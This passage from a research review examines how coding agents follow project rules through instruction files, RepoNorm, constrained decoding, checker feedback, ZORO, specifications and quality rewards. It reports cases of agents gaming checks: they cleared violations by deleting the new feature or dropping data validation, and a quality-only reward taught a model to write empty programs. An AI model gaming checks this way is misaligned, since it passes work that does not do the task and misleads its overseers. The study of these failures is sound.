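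The study did not test the same agents without the instruction files, so even perfect checks wouldn't show that the files caused the agents to comply. In the SWE-CC experiment, agents followed most Python style rules whether or not anyone had listed the rules.

These results don't necessarily contradict the finding that agents follow instruction files well, because the two studies measured mostly different instructions. Gloaguen and colleagues counted commands that agents ran, while Voria and colleagues excluded most instructions to run commands because running a command usually leaves no trace in a commit. An agent may reliably use the package manager specified in a file and still break the same file's rule on naming tests.

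### RepoNorm and rules that nobody has collected

Writing a good instruction file takes time, and the rules may be scattered over contributor guides, configuration files and the code itself. He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents*, present RepoNorm, which collects them before anyone gives the agent a task:

1. It extracts stated rules from the project's documents, settings and automated workflows.
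2. It looks for unstated conventions by having a model propose a pattern and then testing the pattern on other code in the project.
3. It checks each candidate against the evidence, including the project's history if a question remains open. It then accepts the candidate, rejects it or sets it aside for review.
4. It writes the accepted rules into a set of pages arranged by folder. Each rule comes with its scope, conditions, exceptions and evidence.

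The second step matters because a pattern can look more general than it is. Jinja, a library for generating web pages, has functions called filters that reduce a list to a single value, and several of them return "undefined" when the list is empty. A model might propose this as a rule for all such filters, but for an empty list `sum` returns its starting value, normally zero, and `join` returns an empty string. RepoNorm therefore narrows the rule to filters that pick an element from the list, such as `first` and `max`.

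The trial used 121 tasks from six fairly small Python projects, with an average of about eight applicable rules per task. Three inexpensive models attempted every task with and without RepoNorm's pages. The arrows show the effect of adding them:

| Model | Compliance, contribution rules | Compliance, behaviour rules | Passed the tests | Passed the tests and kept every rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
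| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 34% → 49% | 96% → 96% | 60% → 69% | 4 → 10 tasks |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 32% → 43% | 95% → 94% | 45% → 52% | 3 → 6 tasks |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 25% → 33% | 88% → 90% | 31% → 36% | 1 → 2 tasks |

Contribution rules set requirements for a change such as tests, documentation and style. In one Jinja task, the patch Qwen wrote without RepoNorm passed all 171 behaviour checks and included tests and updated documentation, but lacked the changelog entry that the contributor guide requires. Behaviour rules cover what the code does, and agents followed nearly all of them anyway.

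He et al. report relative gains of 32% to 45% in compliance with the contribution rules, which correspond to increases of 8 to 15 percentage points. Pass rates also rose, but not by a statistically significant amount after correction for multiple comparisons. In the same trial, a guide to each codebase generated by a tool called CodeWiki did little to improve compliance, so the gains probably came from having explicit rules and not just from having more to read.

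The agents improved even though the pages fully covered only 35 of the 160 rules the researchers used for scoring, and partly covered another 28. A looser setting fully covered 84 rules, but the share of entirely correct entries fell from 86% to 75%. Nobody tested whether agents did better with that setting. The trial used one run per task and no top-tier models. Stronger agents might find more of these rules themselves, or make better use of the pages.

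### Why the results differ

Pass rates can't measure most of what these files are meant to do. For their new tasks, Gloaguen and colleagues had a model write tests that any solution to the described problem should pass, then corrected by hand any that were too specific to the original patch. This makes the tests fair, but a patch could pass them while breaking every rule in the invented file. The researchers also added detail to vague task descriptions, which supplied some of the information that a project's file might otherwise have provided.

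The trials by Khatri and by Gloaguen and colleagues estimated how instruction files affect the probability of passing the tests, but the main expected effect of such a file is to make passing patches more likely to be acceptable. In SWE-CC, which measured both test results and compliance with a project's rules, listing those rules in one file raised compliance but hardly changed pass rates.

This explanation has a gap because none of these trials ran the same tasks with and without an ordinary developer-written file and then counted the rules each patch broke. RepoNorm's pages and SWE-CC's list of rules are more thorough than a typical AGENTS.md, and neither experiment used files that developers had written for agents. It is reasonable to expect some gain from a good developer-written file, but the size of that gain is unknown.

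### Stale rules, contradictions and extra work

Instruction files don't always increase running time or token use. According to Voria and colleagues' summary, Lulla and colleagues found that AGENTS.md files were associated with 29% less running time and 17% fewer tokens. One of Khatri's projects suggests how a file can save time. Its AGENTS.md included a warning that the full test suite takes over 20 minutes, and with that warning in the prompt, Claude Code ran the full suite 2.4 times per attempt instead of 3.7. Its average time fell by about a quarter, although with only five tasks this could be chance. RepoNorm's pages, by contrast, increased the tokens used for coding by 34% because the agents had more to read and more rules to satisfy.

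Longer instructions may also distract agents from the task. GPT-5.2 used 20% more reasoning tokens with developer-written files, which Gloaguen and colleagues interpret as a sign that the additional requirements made the tasks harder. They found no significant link between a file's length and the pass rate, but they didn't test whether agents break more of the rules in a longer file. Anthropic advises keeping each file under 200 lines so that agents follow the rules more reliably. This advice is company guidance rather than the result of a published trial, but it fits the experiments in which added text weakened a rule earlier in the prompt.

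A rule can also become outdated. Suppose the shop's developers replace `unique()` with a better function but keep the old one so that existing code still runs. An agent that follows the example file will keep adding calls to the old function, and no test will fail. Even if the surrounding code uses the new function, the agent may still follow the file, because in the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, a written rule with priority over existing code was nearly always followed. Zarzycki found that 82% of the projects with these files had edited them at least once, which shows some maintenance but not that the rules are current. Collecting rules automatically doesn't remove the problem. RepoNorm's pages become outdated as a project changes, as He and colleagues acknowledge, and about one entry in seven contained an error from the start.

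None of these trials measured how much harm an outdated or contradictory rule does. Claude Code has a command that looks for conflicting instructions and for references to files that no longer exist. It could find a reference to `unique()` if the function had been deleted, but probably not if the function still worked and the developers no longer wanted it used, unless they had recorded the change somewhere.

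Gloaguen and colleagues recommend leaving out anything an agent can already find in the project, and Anthropic suggests cutting folder listings and keeping known pitfalls, reasons and unusual conventions. By that standard, the first line of the invented file should go. The ban on `dict.fromkeys()` could move to a hook, a command the harness runs at a fixed point regardless of the model's output. The rule about extending existing components would have to stay in the file, because a simple script can't detect when two components do nearly the same job.

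## Trials of checks, specifications and rewards beyond tests

An instruction file works only if the model follows it, and agents broke many rules that were in their prompts. Other remedies don't depend on the model following instructions. Software can block forbidden tokens as the model writes, or inspect the finished code and send it back for repair. People can agree on a specification before coding starts, or train the model with a reward for more than passing tests. All of these depend on somebody stating the requirement in a form a machine can apply.

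### Blocking tokens as the model writes

In constrained decoding, a program checks each token before adding it to the output. Suppose a model is writing TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with type rules, and the variable `name` holds text. The model has written `let n: number = name`. These are made-up probabilities for the next token:

| Next token | Probability | Can the line still become valid? |
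|---|---|---|
| `;` | 70% | No, because text isn't a number |
| `.` | 25% | Yes, for example as `name.length` |
| `)` | 5% | No, because no bracket is open |

Without the constraint, the model would usually write the semicolon, and the compiler would later reject the line. The constraint allows only the full stop, and the check repeats for the next token. The finished line will have valid types, but the user may not have wanted the length of the name.

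The check runs on an unfinished program, so it suits rules about grammar, types and banned names, such as `dict.fromkeys(` in the online shop.

Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues found in *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) that a constraint can make a model's output worse if it also rejects some valid programs. ("Alignment" here means the overlap between what the model tends to write, what the constraint accepts and what the language allows, not agreement with the user's intent.) They tested an existing TypeScript constraint on six open models with 2 to 34 billion parameters. The constraint handles most of the language but not imports, user-defined types or calls to functions that appear later in the file. Qwen2.5 32B solved 82% of one set of short tasks without the constraint and 72% with it, and models also did better without it in nearly every other comparison.

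One task was to count even and odd palindromes. The model's natural solution called a function that it would define further down, which TypeScript permits:

```ts
if (isPalindrome(i)) ...   // natural choice, but the constraint blocks it
if (isNaN(i)) ...          // what the model wrote instead
```

The model had already written `is` when the constraint blocked the rest of the name, so it completed the word as `isNaN`, an existing function that tests whether a value is "not a number". The resulting code had valid types but was wrong. In other runs, the model repeated the same tokens until it reached the time or length limit.

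The largest loss came when Biagiola and colleagues banned the optional space before an equals sign in TOML, a format for configuration files. The share of files that Qwen3-Coder-Next got exactly right fell from 62.5% to 1.9%, because almost every attempt ran out of time or tokens. Qwen2.5 32B lost less than two percentage points under the same ban, and a ban on comments harmed none of the three models tested. The damage therefore depends on how strongly a rule conflicts with how a particular model usually writes. Many project style rules also forbid something the language allows. For spacing, it is probably safer to let the model write as usual and run an automatic formatter afterwards.

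Biagiola and colleagues tried two fixes:

1. They retrained the model with a reward for programs that the constraint accepts. This raised Qwen2.5 32B's constrained score from 72% to 78%, still below the 82% it reached without the constraint. The test set included the problems used for training, so the gain may be smaller on new ones.
2. They used complete rules, which accept every valid program. With a complete TOML grammar, exact matches rose from 31% to 48% for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and by one point for Qwen2.5 32B, but didn't change for Qwen3-Coder-Next.

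Complete rules are often impossible for languages with complex type systems. Larger models already make few grammar mistakes, so constrained decoding mainly helps small models write code that parses and compiles.

### Returning violations to the agent

Other checks wait until the agent has written something. Besides linters, they include type checkers, which find values of the wrong kind, and architecture tests, which compare the dependencies between parts of a program with the ones the project permits. *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents* (2026) names ArchUnit as a tool for such tests. The harness runs the checks after an edit and adds any violations to the agent's prompt. For the online shop, they might look like this:

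```
shop/orders/export.py:42   use unique(), not dict.fromkeys()
shop/orders/totals.py:3    order code must not import from shop/web/
```

The agent then edits the code, and the checks run again until the code passes or the agent runs out of attempts. *ContextCov* (2026) presents a system that generates such checks from a project's instruction file. For example, the code editor VS Code has a rule against unnecessary brackets around a function's parameter, so a contributor should write `event => {` and not `(event) => {`. Both forms work, but a model may have learned the wrong one from other projects.

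Wynter (2026), in *Fixed or Deleted?*, measured how much such feedback helps. The trial used 25 pull requests containing 31 planted defects, mostly violations of project rules, in ten open-source projects. Claude Code attempted each pull request five times with each model. In one condition it had to review the change and fix any problems. In the other it received the location of each violation and the goal of the repair from CodeAssure, a commercial checker. This table gives the share of runs in which the agent repaired every defect, the code compiled and the new feature remained:

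| Model | Own review | Checker's findings |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26% | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 46% | 90% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 45% | 93% |

Without the checker, the agents fixed nearly all the defects that were visible in the code, such as a renamed function whose callers still used the old name. They repaired only 11% to 42% of the architecture-rule cases without the checker's findings and 78% to 100% with them, by a count that didn't require the code to compile.

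This comparison favours the checker, because an agent working alone first had to discover that a rule existed. The trial didn't include an agent that had all the relevant rules in its prompt but no checker. Wynter's company also makes CodeAssure. The checker detected all 31 planted defects, so the trial provides little evidence about violations it would miss. Nine free tools, run without project-specific rules, found 8 of the 31.

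An incomplete list of findings can do harm. In one pull request, four calls to a function lacked a required argument, and CodeAssure reported only one of them. In four of its five runs, Haiku fixed only that call, although it had repaired the whole defect every time without the checker.

Agents also cleared violations by deleting the new feature. Fable did this in 44 of 125 runs when it worked alone, in 17 runs when it had the checker's findings, and in none once CodeAssure also reported deleted files. But some agents kept the file and removed only the part that broke the rule. In two Python pull requests, where a rule forbade one layer of the program from importing another, several repairs dropped the data validation that needed the import. A test of that validation would have caught the loss, so checks for rules work best alongside tests for the feature.

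### When fewer warnings don't mean better code

General-purpose linters have a further weakness, which is that their warnings only approximate what makes code easy to maintain. Kadam (2026), in *Beyond Passing Tests*, reviewed 628 studies of ways to make AI-written code more readable, efficient or secure, then re-ran many of the methods with equal numbers of model calls. Here are three results for Claude Opus 5.5:

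| Method | Maintainability warnings per 1,000 lines | Quality rating out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 21.4 | 4.30 |
| Best of four attempts | 15.3 | 4.73 |
| Repeated repair from warnings | 7.8 | 4.53 |

The second method made four attempts and kept the one that passed the visible tests with the fewest warnings. In the main comparison, the repair loop's code had the fewest warnings for all four models, but a model acting as judge rated it below the second method's code each time. Human raters found no clear difference between the two. The loop also lowered scores on one old coding benchmark but not on programming contests held after the models' training ended, so its effect on correctness is uncertain.

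Kadam also cites a user study in which reviewers rejected 55% of the revisions that had satisfied CodeQL, a code-analysis tool. This gap between passing a check and satisfying reviewers matters less for a project's own rules. If the maintainers want everyone to call `unique()`, a warning about `dict.fromkeys()` identifies exactly what they object to, whereas a warning about a long function is only a sign that the function may be hard to read.

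### Making the agent prove each rule

Some rules leave no trace in the finished code, such as asking the user before adding a new colour. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ZORO*, present a tool that makes an agent account for these rules too:

1. The agent writes a plan, and a separate model attaches the relevant rules to each step.
2. After finishing a step, the agent runs a command to submit evidence for each strict rule. For some rules, the evidence must include a test.
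3. If any evidence is missing, the command refuses to mark the step as complete and lists the outstanding rules.
4. The user reads the evidence and can reword a rule that the agent applied badly.

In one example, the agent added a field to a database and tried to move to the next step. The command blocked it because a rule required existing records to have a value for the new field. The agent then wrote and tested a script to add the missing values.

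The researchers compared versions of this process on nine features in two applications they had built, using the agent Cline with Claude Sonnet 4.6. With the rules only in AGENTS.md, the agent followed 51% of them. Attaching the rules to the plan raised this to 68%, and requiring proof as well raised it to 80%. Compliance rose from 35% to 87% for rules about the agent's process and from 59% to 75% for rules about the code. The agent also completed somewhat more of the requested features, but the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers ran each feature only once per condition, so the figures are rough.

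The command can detect missing evidence, but the agent writes the evidence and the user has to judge it. Ma and colleagues found that many of the remaining failures came from the wording of the rules, because the agent followed the text but missed its purpose. When 12 experienced programmers tried Zoro, they reworded 13 rules that the agent had misapplied in their first task, and the agent applied 12 of them correctly in the second. The two tasks were different, so the new wording may not explain all of the improvement.

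### Agreeing on a specification before coding

*The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development* (2026) describes spec-driven development, in which developers write a specification, a plan and a list of tasks before the agent writes any code. For the pagination request, a specification with the line "load more orders as the reader scrolls" would have revealed the misreading.

But the agent often writes the specification too. *Is This Code Mine?* (2026) found that agents had committed every specification in six student projects. The prompts asking for a specification had a median length of 120 words, and one read only "you can write the spec". A student who approves such a specification without reading it carefully has approved the agent's guesses.

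Evidence from working developers is mostly descriptive. In *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*, Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 practitioners and examined 266 active repositories. They suggest that individual developers may benefit mainly from clarifying what they want before they delegate the work. Interviewees said they compared the code with the specification when a change was finished, but rarely afterwards. Specifications that included implementation details tended to become outdated.

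*Specification-first convergence with an AI coding agent* (2026) reports a more demanding case, a change to a basic design assumption that affected 189 files in a codebase of 717,000 lines. The developer finalized the specification in advance, then had the agent repeatedly compare the code with it and correct any deviations. The agent made 116 corrections over 17 rounds, so it clearly hadn't followed the specification fully the first time. The first seven rounds produced 10, 12, 9, 21, 2, 7 and 8 corrections, which shows that a low count didn't mean the work was nearly done. Nobody reviewed the code and the project had no suitable tests, so we don't know what the agent missed.

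### Proving that code meets a specification

With a formal specification, the work has three steps, according to *Beyond Type-checking* (2026): translating the request into a specification, writing the code, and proving that the code satisfies the specification. Only the first step involves the user's intent, and no proof can check it. Suppose the online shop wants to take 10% off orders of $100 or more:

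```
code:                    if total > 100: result = 0.9 × total
copied from the code:    total > 100  →  result = 0.9 × total   proof succeeds
taken from the request:  total ≥ 100  →  result = 0.9 × total   proof fails
```

The code is wrong for an order of exactly $100, and a specification derived from that code repeats the error. A specification can also be too weak, like the earlier one that an empty list always satisfied. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) identifies both faults as reasons an incorrect program can pass verification.

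*SWE-Proof* (2026), a trial on realistic coding tasks, suggests that getting a correct specification is now the main obstacle. Asking an agent to write its own specification and verify its code against it didn't increase the share of tasks it resolved. Supplying a correct specification raised that share from 85.0% to 95.1%, which removed about two thirds of the failures. However, the benchmark uses tasks with known solutions, which a real project doesn't have when somebody reports a bug. A correct specification may also supply details that the original request left out.

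Testing a specification on examples can expose its errors more reliably than having another model judge it. *AfterVibe* (2026) cites research in which running specifications on examples caught errors that model judges had missed. In the shop example, asking what a $100 order should cost would be enough to expose the error.

### Rewards for maintainability, security and style

Training could make models write better code by default, so that fewer violations need repair. The test-only rewards described earlier don't measure maintainability or security, but a reward that leaves out tests is worse. Kadam describes a reinforcement-learning experiment in which a model trained only for code quality learned to write programs that were empty or contained only comments. An empty file has no long functions, duplicated code or insecure calls, and in another study effectively empty output earned a perfect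 maintainability score.

Adding a test score to the quality score helps, but not completely. In this made-up example, a pass is worth 1 point and the quality score runs from 0 to 1:

| Program | Quality only | Tests plus quality | Quality counts only after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty file | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Tidy attempt that fails one test | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Untidy program that passes | 0.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

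With the simple sum, a model that can't solve a task earns more from an empty file than from a serious attempt. The reward in the last column removes that incentive. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 50 papers, recommends this approach for preferences about secondary qualities where possible. The approach still depends on good tests, because a program that cheats on them would also earn the full reward.

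Kadam trained two Gemma 4 models, with 26 and 31 billion parameters, using a reward that required code to pass tests and trigger no analyser warnings. Neither model ended up writing empty code. Compared with the untrained models given the same number of attempts, they produced about a third fewer maintainability warnings, and the share of programs with a security warning fell by 8 to 9 percentage points. Neither the share of programs that were both secure and functional nor human ratings of quality changed reliably. The training taught the models to avoid analyser warnings, but any wider improvement was too small to detect.

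The same gap appeared when Kadam re-tested 29 published methods for improving security, not all of which involve training. Twenty-three produced fewer security warnings than choosing the best of about four attempts, but only six produced a larger share of code that was both secure and functional. Most research wouldn't reveal such side effects, since only 15 of the 124 training studies in the review measured any quality that the method wasn't designed to improve.

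Rewards from automatic checks can also save training time. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (Ouyang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) compared five rewards on four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Checking the code without running it cut training time by up to half for some models and improved the results of three of the four. But the researchers measured success only by tests, so their results don't show whether the code became easier to maintain.

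Training suits qualities that most projects want. A company could train a model to prefer its own `unique()` function, but would have to retrain the model whenever the rule changed.

### Cost, coverage and human judgement

The available cost figures use different units and mostly leave out people's time:

| Remedy | Constraints it can reach | Reported cost | What people still decide |
|---|---|---|---|
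| Constrained decoding | Grammar, types, banned names | Up to about 12% of TypeScript attempts hit a limit | Whether the rules reject valid code |
| Returned violations | Rules a program can detect | 1.9 to 2.8 times as much per change | Which rules to enforce, and whether a repair keeps the feature's purpose |
| Zoro | Coding and process rules | About 4 times the tokens | How to word the rules, and whether the evidence is convincing |
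| Written specification | Anything the developer can describe | 22 to 105 minutes per round in the large case study | Whether the text is right and up to date |
| Formal specification | Behaviour | No comparable figure | Whether it states the intent |
| Training | Qualities that many projects share | Hours to days per run for the Gemma models | Whether the score measures real quality |

Extra checking can cost less than a larger model. In Wynter's trial, Sonnet with the checker's findings cost $0.17 per change and repaired 90% of the cases, while Fable working alone cost $0.91 and repaired 45%. These figures exclude licences and other expenses, so a small project with few changes might not save money.

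A script can't check the shop's rule about extending existing components, but a tool like Zoro could require the agent to list the components it considered and explain why it didn't extend any of them. A reviewer would then have something specific to check, but would still need to know the components well enough to judge the explanation.
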